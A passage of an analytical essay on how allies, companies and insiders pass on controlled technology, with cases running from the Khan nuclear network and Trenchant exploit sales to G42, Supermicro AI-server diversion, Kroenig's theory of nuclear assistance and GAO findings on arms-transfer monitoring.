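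At least one official at the International Atomic Energy Agency doubted that the Tinners were the only people with the advanced design. According to another Dawn report, the agency worried because members of the network held sensitive information in electronic form, which was easy to pass on. Swiss prosecutors opposed Marco Tinner's release on bail partly because they thought he might still have some of this information.

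Centrifuges are much easier to recover than design files. Inspectors in Libya could count the machines, compare them with shipping records and send them to the United States. They could not be sure of recovering every copy of a design, since someone may have copied the file without leaving a record. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, pointed out that the advanced warhead design would have suited Iran and North Korea, which both had difficulty making a warhead small enough for their missiles. This is a good reason to worry that they bought the design, but there is no public proof that either did.

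### A recent theft of hacking tools

Peter Williams, an Australian executive at an American defense contractor, stole software from his employer. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's electronic intelligence agency, before joining the business that became Trenchant, a subsidiary of L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break into a device, and sells them only to the US government and selected allies.

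On October 29, 2025, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison on February 24, 2026. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to his former employer and its parent company, though prosecutors had wanted $35 million.

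This was theft by an insider rather than diversion by a state. Australia did not order it or profit from it, and Williams acknowledged that he had harmed the intelligence services of both countries. He also stole from an American company, so calling Australia the holder would be misleading, although he took some of the code from Trenchant's network in Sydney. Williams most resembles Fuchs in that both men came from an ally and betrayed organizations that trusted them. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that some of its code had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation, and he continued selling after the company dismissed another employee.

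The code spread beyond its first buyer. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians. On the day he was sentenced, the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian broker, Operation Zero, and said the firm had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", which the Treasury did not name. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) notes that these were the first sanctions under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, also listed individuals linked to the firm's owner, one of them based in Uzbekistan, in its notice *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026).

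Operation Zero publicly offers exploits to the Russian government. Williams's lawyer argued that the company also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the tools would go to any government. Delivery to the Russian state is likely, but the public evidence proves only the sale to a Russian company.

Exploits are as easy to copy as model weights, but they lose their value when the maker of the targeted software fixes the flaw. Williams's contracts therefore offered extra payments for keeping the tools working, in one case $10,000 a month for at least three months. As with the servicing of the Harpy drones, the buyer needed continued help from someone with access to the latest version. The owner of a stolen exploit also has a partial remedy. If it tells the software maker about the flaw, an update can disable the stolen copies on every device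 that installs it. The European governments had no such remedy against Khan.

Another possible leak came to light in March 2026. Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a set of iPhone hacking tools that foreign spies and criminals had used and that researchers thought might be American in origin, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). In *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which two unnamed former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Some people speculate that Williams was the source, but the public court records do not specify which tools he sold.

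## Companies and trading hubs: Toshiba, G42 and AI chips

Peter Williams sold his employer's code without the company's knowledge. A company can also sell controlled technology to a rival as part of its ordinary business. It has export paperwork, a shipping department and a plausible reason to deal with foreign customers. Its government may know nothing about the sale, may prefer not to look into it, or may be involved. Outsiders have trouble telling which, because an involved government would probably claim ignorance.

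### Machine tools for a Soviet shipyard

Between 1982 and 1984, a Soviet shipyard in Leningrad received four large milling machines that could cut ship propellers very precisely. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba Machine built them, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computerized controllers. Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler machine.

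A former employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and acted only in 1987, under American pressure. They did not know about the sale when it happened, but their later failure to investigate looks more like indifference.

The core technology was Japanese and Norwegian, so this was a breach of a shared embargo rather than a diversion of American technology. American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. This may be partly true, but the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

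### The report about G42 and Huawei

G42 is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. If G42 passed on sensitive technology, it would be hard to argue that the company was unconnected to the state.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. China then used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed the improvement would give Chinese fighters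 more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

Software can extend a missile's range without a new motor. The motor of a long-range air-to-air missile burns out well before the missile reaches its target, so the missile coasts for much of the way and loses speed to air resistance. A program that sends it on a higher path, through thinner air, and avoids unnecessary turns leaves it with more speed at the end. Similar calculations are useful for drones and space rockets, so a company could sell such software for civilian use.

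G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew the technology would help the Chinese military. Middle East Eye adds that the UAE may not have broken any laws. But a telecommunications company is an odd customer for flight software, so G42 would have had reason to ask why Huawei wanted it.

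The Financial Times based its report of the transfer on six unnamed people familiar with the intelligence, according to the India.com article *THIS Muslim Country supplied India's biggest enemy technology* (2025). That is more support than most anonymous stories have, so the intelligence probably existed. But all six could have been describing the same few intercepts or informants, and none of the underlying evidence is public. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that is critical of technology sales to the Gulf, still called G42's involvement "unconfirmed" in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025).

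It is also unclear whether the technology was American. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats attacking the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, states, citing the Financial Times, that intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology". Other accounts of the Financial Times article differ. Middle East Eye refers to "G42 technology", and The Week reports that nobody has a clear idea of what G42 shared. The doubt about legality also suggests that officials had not established an American origin, because Huawei was under American sanctions and sending it controlled American software would normally have required an American license. If the software was G42's own, the case resembles the Phalcon, in which a friendly state tried to sell China a product it had developed itself.

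### The conditions on G42

By the time of this intelligence, American officials were already worried about G42's Chinese partners. G42 used Huawei equipment and had worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI. Washington had leverage because G42 wanted advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use.

Officials considered blacklisting G42, which would have cut it off from American technology, but decided to negotiate first. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Tahnoon that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June the Americans gave Tahnoon a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he agreed to them. These details come from Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow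 the Emirates*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. That December, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides," according to Fortune (2023).

Estevez thought G42 was keeping its promises, but others in the administration did not, so the White House asked the CIA for an independent assessment. The agency sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. He examined G42's leadership, partners and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. He also advised the Emiratis on how to satisfy Washington. When American intelligence contradicted Xiao's assurances, Gannon informally told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. Nasha Niva reports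 that G42 got rid of $150 million worth of Huawei equipment.

Gannon's two roles make the result harder to trust. If an investigator tells a company what he has found, the company can fix the problem or hide it better, and either way he will stop seeing it. In June 2024 Gannon flew to Washington with Tahnoon on one of the Emirati royal family's planes, and after leaving the CIA he became a consultant to American businesses in the Emirates. None of this shows that his judgment was wrong, and the removal of the equipment is a concrete change. But White House officials who favored cooperation generally distrusted CIA analysts' assessments and asked Gannon for his personal opinion instead.

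Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The Biden administration had held up the investment until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, according to FDD. The companies developed a binding security framework for the deal in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out (Fortune, 2024). Supporters of the partnership also argued that excluding the UAE would drive it toward Beijing.

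Critics doubted that the break with China was complete. The Senate Democrats' report cites press accounts suggesting that G42 had tried to obscure its Chinese ties by moving its business holdings in China to a new investment firm. In a letter of August 2026 on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that American agencies had intercepted Chinese communications about using the relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. If so, the technology could have been stolen even if G42 had broken with China completely and kept all its promises.

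In May 2025 the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first license for G42 itself came only in November and covered 35,000 chips. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to it, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

### The Emirates rule of July 2026

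On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring such licenses for the Emirati government and certain companies. The companies approved in the Federal Register are G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*.

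The government's main reason was the UAE's value as a military partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion of sensitive technology and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule describes the country as a regional leader in trade controls. There were also commercial reasons. The UAE promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States, and the change would create revenue for American technology companies, as Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) pointed out.

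The UAE's support in a war is good evidence that it is on friendly terms with the United States, but much weaker evidence that an Emirati data center can keep out Chinese intelligence. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown it could "keep a data center secure".

In her letter, Warren also objects to the UAE's new place in a group of countries that includes Britain and Australia. Unlike the others, the UAE belongs to none of the four main international export-control regimes, whose members coordinate their rules. She calls it a leading transshipment hub for the illicit diversion of controlled technology to the Middle East and China. She cites a Politico report that the administration overruled Commerce Department staff who had warned about diversion to China.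 That report may well be right, but the staff's analysis is not public.

Warren overstates the rule in the letter by writing that G42 gained license-free access to AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". The rule approves G42 only for advanced computing items, while the Emirati government may also receive military and space technology.

Critics also suspect a corrupt motive. Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors tied to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The deal is a reason to examine the decision more closely, but it does not show whether G42 will let the chips or their computing power reach China.

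The most specific security argument concerns remote use. Just Security's article points out that the limits on Chinese customers' access to Emirati data centers were conditions of the export licenses, so they disappear when no license is required. The rule requires every end user of the chips to be an approved entity, but it does not explicitly cover customers who rent computing time over the internet. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. However, the Bureau expects about 50 fewer license applications a year, each of which would have let it refuse the export or set conditions in advance.

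The change is less exceptional compared with the treatment of other countries. Since May 2025 the Bureau had enforced its worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain groups of countries and for companies with Chinese parents. Many buyers elsewhere could already receive these chips without a license, while Emirati companies outside the approved list still needed one after July 2026. There is no public evidence that G42 has sent restricted chips to China. The chips in the main criminal cases went through other countries.

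### From an American factory to a Chinese customer

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send American AI servers to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. Prosecutors did not accuse Supermicro itself.

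According to prosecutors, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, so the deal looked like an ordinary sale to a customer outside China. The servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips (Fortune, 2026). Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, and they traveled through Taiwan to Southeast Asia. There, people working for the scheme repackaged them and sent them to China with false documents, according to Converge Digest.

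The Southeast Asian company was supposed to be storing the servers in a warehouse. To get through inspections, the defendants allegedly filled it with thousands of dummy servers, physical copies of Supermicro's products. Fortune (2026) reported that surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the dummies' boxes. The same dummies allegedly fooled a Commerce Department audit.

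This is a serious weakness in end-use monitoring, the supplier's checks that exported goods are still where they should be. In the Israeli cases of the 1980s and early 1990s, American officials made very few checks. In this case they did inspect, but a serial number on a box does not prove that the original server is inside. If the dummies did not work, an inspector could have exposed them by switching on a random sample, though even that test could show only that the real servers were in the warehouse that day.

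Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports, and Chang was still a fugitive in March. Sun's plea makes it very probable that restricted servers reached China, although a conspiracy conviction does not by itself prove that every shipment arrived. The evidence of diversion is therefore much stronger in this case than in the report about G42 and Huawei.

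The amount diverted is less certain. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Many headlines put the diverted total at $2.5 billion, but Converge Digest describes that figure as the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Assuming an average price of about $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 50,000. This one customer may therefore have received more chips than the 35,000 that Washington licensed for G42 after months of negotiation.

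Prosecutors have described the recipients only as Chinese customers, so the public record doesn't show who used the chips or for what. The New York Times reported in June 2026 that procurement documents showed the Chinese military seeking Nvidia chips before and after the United States restricted them, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The documents do not connect this procurement to Supermicro's servers. Washington has also authorized the sale of some higher-end chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, so China does not depend entirely on smugglers.

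Other prosecutions suggest that the method is fairly common. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. According to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), the Justice Department unsealed an indictment in December 2026 accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. The charges are still unproven. Such cases don't measure the total volume of smuggling, because they include only schemes that investigators found.

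In these cases the holder is a trading or data center company rather than a government. None of the charges depends on officials in Southeast Asia having approved the shipments. The officials may not have known about them, since a server in a shipping container looks like other computer equipment and a busy port handles a great many containers.

### Using chips without importing them

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them to China. It can set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia to buy servers containing the chips and install them in a local data center. Engineers in China send data and programs to the servers over the internet, train a model there and download the result. The chips stay at the address on the export documents, so an inspector who checked every serial number would find nothing wrong.

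The file that reaches China in this case contains the weights of the Chinese company's own model. The American technology is in the chips, which never leave the holder's territory, so this is not onward diversion in the strict sense. But the American controls are meant to limit how much advanced computing power China can use, and for that purpose it matters little whether the chips are in Shanghai or Malaysia. The one difference is that the United States might later persuade Malaysia to shut off access, which it could not persuade China to do.

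The law on such purchases became unclear. In November 2023 the United States began requiring a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operated elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement, for the most advanced chips, into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but did not make clear whether the older requirement still applied.

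On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said that sellers had needed a license to supply the chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the non-enforcement policy never covered those subsidiaries. FDD accordingly calls the chips "unlawfully procured", while Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) describes the purchases as legal. The Bureau's interpretation may be correct, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a seller knowingly broke a rule when the government had announced that it was not enforcing the regulation containing it.

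Tom's Hardware cites one source who told the South China Morning Post that the number of chips involved was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The article applies this figure to servers in its text and to chips in its headline, and one server usually contains several chips. Chips are the more plausible unit, but the figure is still one person's guess. The article also mentions a 366 percent increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Some of that increase must reflect data centers for other customers, so it can't serve as an estimate of Chinese purchases. FDD concludes that nobody outside knows the number.

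The guidance did little about chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already installed. Legitimate data center operators may keep using and servicing them until the Bureau says otherwise. The government could have ordered the operators to stop, but it might have had trouble enforcing the order in another country.

A Chinese developer can also rent time on chips bought by a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, since the rule about subsidiaries does not apply. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of people smuggling suitcases full of storage drives to rented servers abroad to train models. Carrying drives abroad is slower and less convenient than owning a data center, but customs officers are unlikely to notice a few in a traveler's luggage.

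Ownership rules can also fail inside the United States, because the guidance covers only destinations outside the country. A Chinese-owned company based in America can therefore buy chips without exporting anything. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation in November found that some such companies had then leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Exporting the chips may require a license, depending on the buyer and destination, but leasing time on a server that stays in the United States would not move any hardware across a border.

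The Commerce Department has since widened its controls. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would require licenses, with an exception for certain American-headquartered buyers. Such a requirement would let officials question a buyer before the servers ship and bar the buyer from renting them to Chinese customers, though officials would still have to check whether the buyer's answers were true.

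## Why friendly states pass technology on, and what restrains them

A broker who smuggles restricted chips to China does it for the money and may never need to deal with Washington again. A friendly government has more to lose, because it usually depends on the United States for weapons, trade or protection. Even so, some have approved sales they had good reason to think Washington would dislike.

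### What the holder gains

The ally holding the technology may not fear the buyer. A Chinese Phalcon radar plane over the Taiwan Strait would have endangered American pilots but not Israeli ones. A ban on such sales therefore requires the ally to give up income for another country's security. U.S. Defense Secretary Cohen gave Israel a self-interested reason to stop when he warned in 2000 that the technology could reach Israel's own rivals through China.

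Exports also matter more to a small country's arms industry than to a large country's. Suppose a radar costs $1 billion to develop and $100 million each to build. If the small country's air force buys only ten, each costs $200 million including development. Selling 30 more abroad lowers the average to $125 million. An American manufacturer with an order for 200 from its own air force could reach an average of $105 million without exporting any. A country under a Western arms embargo can be an especially good customer for the small country's manufacturer because it has few other sellers to choose from. China has been such a customer since 1989.

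A holder can also use technology to win favor. Fuhrmann argues in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that countries supply civilian nuclear technology to strengthen their allies, to improve relations with the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Weapons can serve a similar purpose. Israel had been selling arms to China for about a decade before the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1992, and the sales probably helped bring those relations about.

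Sometimes the holder trades one technology for another. China gave Pakistan blueprints for a nuclear weapon and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Matthew Kroenig's 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*. In return, Abdul Qadeer Khan gave China knowledge of the centrifuges whose designs he had stolen in Europe. If this account is right, European technology reached China through Pakistan. But China and Pakistan also shared an enemy, India, so China might have helped even without the trade.

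### Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance

In his book *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig argues that governments help other countries get nuclear weapons mainly for strategic reasons. Many people assume the motive is money, as it might be for a poor country such as North Korea. Kroenig tested his explanation statistically in an earlier article with the same title (2009).

Kroenig studied what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. His companion article *Importing the Bomb* (2009) defines this as help designing or building a nuclear weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that could produce such material. Missiles, bombers and ordinary power reactors do not count. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it.

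The theory starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed country is very hard to invade. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), a short piece adapted from a talk, calls one state powerful relative to another if it could put troops on the other's territory, as the United States could in Iran. If Iran got the bomb, the United States could no longer easily invade it or credibly threaten to. American promises to protect Iran's neighbors would be worth less, and a regional crisis could draw in American forces. A country that could never have invaded Iran would lose none of these options, and might even benefit if the bomb constrained one of its rivals.

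Kroenig therefore expected a state to be less likely to help a country it could invade, and more likely to help one that shares an enemy with it. He also expected states that depend on a superpower for their security to give less help. Superpowers can send forces almost anywhere, so they oppose the spread of nuclear weapons almost everywhere and pressure states that might contribute to it.

Kroenig's data on nuclear assistance from 1951 to 2000 supported all three expectations. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply such help, while economic motives seemed to matter little, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). France's help to Israel illustrates the strategic motive. Egypt led the Arab states opposed to Israel and was supporting a rebellion against French rule in Algeria, so France could weaken its own enemy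 by arming Israel.

The companion article, however, lists only 14 pairs of supplier and recipient, covering 12 recipients. Pakistan accounts for three of the pairs, as supplier to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig argues that Pakistan's government at least implicitly endorsed Khan's sales, but this is uncertain. If Khan was mainly working for himself, money would explain those three cases better than strategy.

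France, Italy and West Germany, all American allies, account for seven of the 14 pairs. France had its own nuclear weapons and was fairly independent of Washington, but Italy and West Germany relied heavily on American protection. Even so, Italy helped Iraq and West Germany helped Brazil with facilities for separating plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Dependence on a superpower may make such transfers less likely, but it does not always prevent them.

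Several countries in the data also went from receiving help to supplying it. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistani technology then went to three more countries. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had come to oppose China's nuclear program so strongly that it considered attacking it. But it could not take back what it had taught Chinese engineers or decide whom China would help next.

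### From nuclear weapons to radars and missiles

Part of this theory also fits conventional weapons. Israel could never have invaded China, so a stronger Chinese air force took no options away from Israel. Israel also depended on a superpower, and American pressure ended the Phalcon sale in 2000 and the Harpy upgrade in 2005. But Israel had agreed to both deals despite this dependence. It may have underestimated how strongly Washington would react, especially since American officials had said little about earlier sales.

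Money probably matters more in sales of conventional weapons than in nuclear assistance. Kroenig argues that nuclear assistance is not very profitable, and governments rarely provide it. Selling radars and missiles is a regular business, with competing manufacturers and customers who come back for spare parts. A radar also does much less than a nuclear weapon to protect its owner from invasion, so the seller usually has less strategic reason to turn down the money.

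*Arming China* (Meijer, Beraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2018) used interviews and diplomatic cables to compare American, British, French and Russian policies on arms sales to China. It attributes the differences to both international and domestic factors. A government's view of China is one influence, and the needs of its arms manufacturers and disputes among its ministries may be others.

Even for nuclear technology, Kroenig may underrate money. In the Strategic Studies Quarterly review, George Michael calls money "the glue" that held Khan's network together, and he thinks North Korea helped Syria mainly for payment. He also points out that much of the trade goes through private firms their governments do not watch closely. A theory of state decisions cannot explain what Klaus Fuchs or Toshiba Machine did, because neither acted on a government's decision to share technology.

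### Whether the supplier finds out

A holder tempted to break its promise has to consider whether the supplier would find out, could prove who was responsible, and would respond. GAO's 2025 report on American arms transfers is a rare look at all three questions, though it covers only arms that the government transferred itself, not those that companies sold under export licenses.

The 158 potential violations in the Pentagon's tracker include misuse of weapons and security lapses as well as unauthorized transfers. GAO mentions five entries that appeared to be unauthorized transfers but does not identify any as a transfer to a rival state. The total therefore does not measure how often allies pass American technology to countries such as China.

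Most of the State Department's information comes from military officials at American embassies. They must make at least one routine check of American equipment each quarter, usually during other work. One official noticed vehicle markings suggesting that the partner had given the vehicles to a unit Washington had not approved. Some sensitive items, such as missiles and night-vision devices, also get an annual inventory by serial number. An official who inspected missiles told GAO that he always checked the container seals and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

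Officials learn of other incidents more haphazardly. According to the tracker, they learned of 12 from the news or social media, 15 from the partners themselves and only two through intelligence channels. A partner that reports its own losses is probably not the one most likely to sell secrets, so the system depends partly on the honesty of the partners it is meant to check. Since 2022, partners in dangerous places have also been able to count their own weapons and send the results to the Americans.

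These checks are much better at detecting missing equipment than leaked knowledge, and the Patriot inspection of 1992 had the same limit. Under the Pentagon's manual, officials are supposed to report signs that a partner is reverse engineering American weapons, but an engineer who measures a component and puts it back may leave no sign of having done so.

### Whether it can identify the holder

When a weapon turns up in a country that was not supposed to have it, the supplier has to work out which recipient it came from. This is hardest when several countries had the same item, as with the American thermal sights that reached Iraqi tanks through China. Checking the serial number can identify the source.

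In April 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American arms, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number, but the responsible official told GAO he had not investigated, and the tracker listed the case as closed in 2024. The department first heard in February 2020 that an American military vehicle had allegedly been transferred to a terrorist organization. Another official could not remember the allegation, and the case was still open five years later.

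Delays were common too. In one incident, Pentagon officials spent more than a year gathering facts before telling the State Department. Of the 53 cases still open in February 2025, 23 were more than three years old. For 43 of the 105 closed cases, the State Department had recorded no finding in the tracker. At one embassy, officials who heard nothing back assumed there had been no violation.

Some of these incidents were surely too trivial to need an international investigation. But the missile case suggests that the United States sometimes fails to identify the holder because nobody tries, even when the evidence is good. A holder that knew this would have less reason to worry about getting caught.

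### Whether it punishes the holder

GAO chose 12 incidents to examine in detail, each involving a different partner. While those incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries. The State Department could document its findings for only two incidents, one of which was a violation.

Officials approved the $46 billion in sales without knowing how most of the investigations would end. That is troubling, but it doesn't mean they rewarded proven misconduct. GAO picked the incidents to illustrate different kinds of problems, so they aren't representative, and some may have been minor or innocent. It would make little sense to stop all sales to a country whenever someone reported a lost pair of night-vision goggles.

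In November 2023, the State Department learned that a partner might have tampered with an American weapon. Tampering could be a sign of reverse engineering, but it could also be an unauthorized repair. As of February 2025, the department had not finished investigating, and the United States was considering giving that partner more weapons of a similar kind.

The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. One was a lapse in security, and the other two, both in the same country, involved a hostile armed group that had American vehicles. None was a sale to a rival, and the department judged all three insubstantial.

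The United States sometimes penalizes countries for unauthorized transfers. After confirming one such transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country responsible and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. The law also allows much harsher measures. But even after a substantial violation, the president can continue cash sales by certifying that ending them would significantly harm American security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding the country in violation.

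### When pressure works

Pressure works best when the holder needs something from the supplier that it cannot easily get elsewhere. Israel needed American aid and advanced weapons in 2000, and access to the new Joint Strike Fighter in 2005. Argentina planned in 1985 to provide Libya with plutonium facilities but dropped the idea under American pressure. Its membership in an American-led defense treaty may have made it more willing to listen.

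Pakistan is the opposite case. The United States needed its help in Afghanistan in the 1980s and so could not easily threaten to cut off aid. Khan's exports began in 1987, while the aid was still flowing. The United States imposed sanctions after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but having already withdrawn support, it had less left to threaten with. By then, according to Michael's review, Pakistan's leaders felt abandoned and no longer beholden to the United States.

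Kroenig argues that North Korea lost its superpower protector when the Soviet Union collapsed, so it could sell nuclear technology without angering a country it depended on. Even when a supplier has good reasons to leave an alliance, its former ally will still have the technology and less reason to guard it.

The supplier also needs time to stop a transfer. The Phalcon project was visible and slow, so American officials could argue about it for months before anything irreversible happened. The plutonium facilities for Libya would also have taken years to build. But the Soviet shipyard already had its milling machines when CoCom heard about them. Washington could punish those responsible, but that could not make the machines less useful to the Soviet Union.

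Agreement within the supplier's government matters because an ally holding the technology can otherwise wait until the objections fade. In 2000 the Pentagon and leading members of Congress both opposed the Phalcon sale, so Israel had little hope that one part of the American government would protect it from another. In 1992, when American officials disagreed about whether Israel had given China Patriot technology, the State Department cleared Israel and the dispute ended without a penalty. But officials are also more likely to agree when the evidence is good, and in 2000 nobody disputed that the sale was taking place.

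### Why suppliers often forgive

A supplier usually shares technology with a country because it wants something in return, such as military bases, intelligence or help in a war. Punishing the country for passing the technology on puts those benefits at risk. In July 2026, for example, Washington improved the export status of the United Arab Emirates, partly because of its support against Iran, despite concerns about diversion.

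The same calculation affects officials at lower levels. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices because they feared disrupting the relationship with the partner. These staff manage arms programs and have to get along with the partner's military as well as check on it, so reporting a violation makes the rest of their work harder.

The United States also has commercial reasons not to cut off a major customer. It transferred a record $117.9 billion in arms and related services in fiscal year 2024. A ban on sales would cost American manufacturers money and might send the customer to Russia, China or Europe. The United States would then lose much of its influence over what that country did with its weapons.

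Punishment often comes too late to recover the technology, so it serves mainly to warn others. That deterrent effect is real but hard to measure, while the damage to the relationship is immediate. Forgiving a single violation is therefore often reasonable. But partners can see how Washington treated earlier violations, and repeated forgiveness makes its next threat less credible.

### American promises about European weapons

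The United States has also been a holder. During the Syrian civil war it bought weapons from Eastern European members of the European Union and apparently passed them to Syrian opposition groups, despite promising not to re-export them. Saudi Arabia did the same. Some of these weapons ended up with the Islamic State.

The evidence comes from Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017). Its investigators documented more than 40,000 items that local forces had recovered from the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. They recorded serial and lot numbers and asked the governments of the producing countries where the goods had been sent. A lot number identifies a batch, so it can show that two rockets found hundreds of kilometers apart came from the same production run.

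For example, Romania delivered a batch of 9,252 anti-tank rockets to the US Army on December 4, 2014. The army had signed an end-user certificate, a document stating who will use the weapons, that prohibited re-export. In June 2016, near the Iraqi border, the Islamic State defeated the New Syrian Army, a group the United States had armed and trained. It then released a video of captured equipment showing a crate with the batch's lot number. Iraqi forces recovered rockets from the same lot near Fallujah at the end of that month, and investigators later found more in Tal Afar and Mosul.

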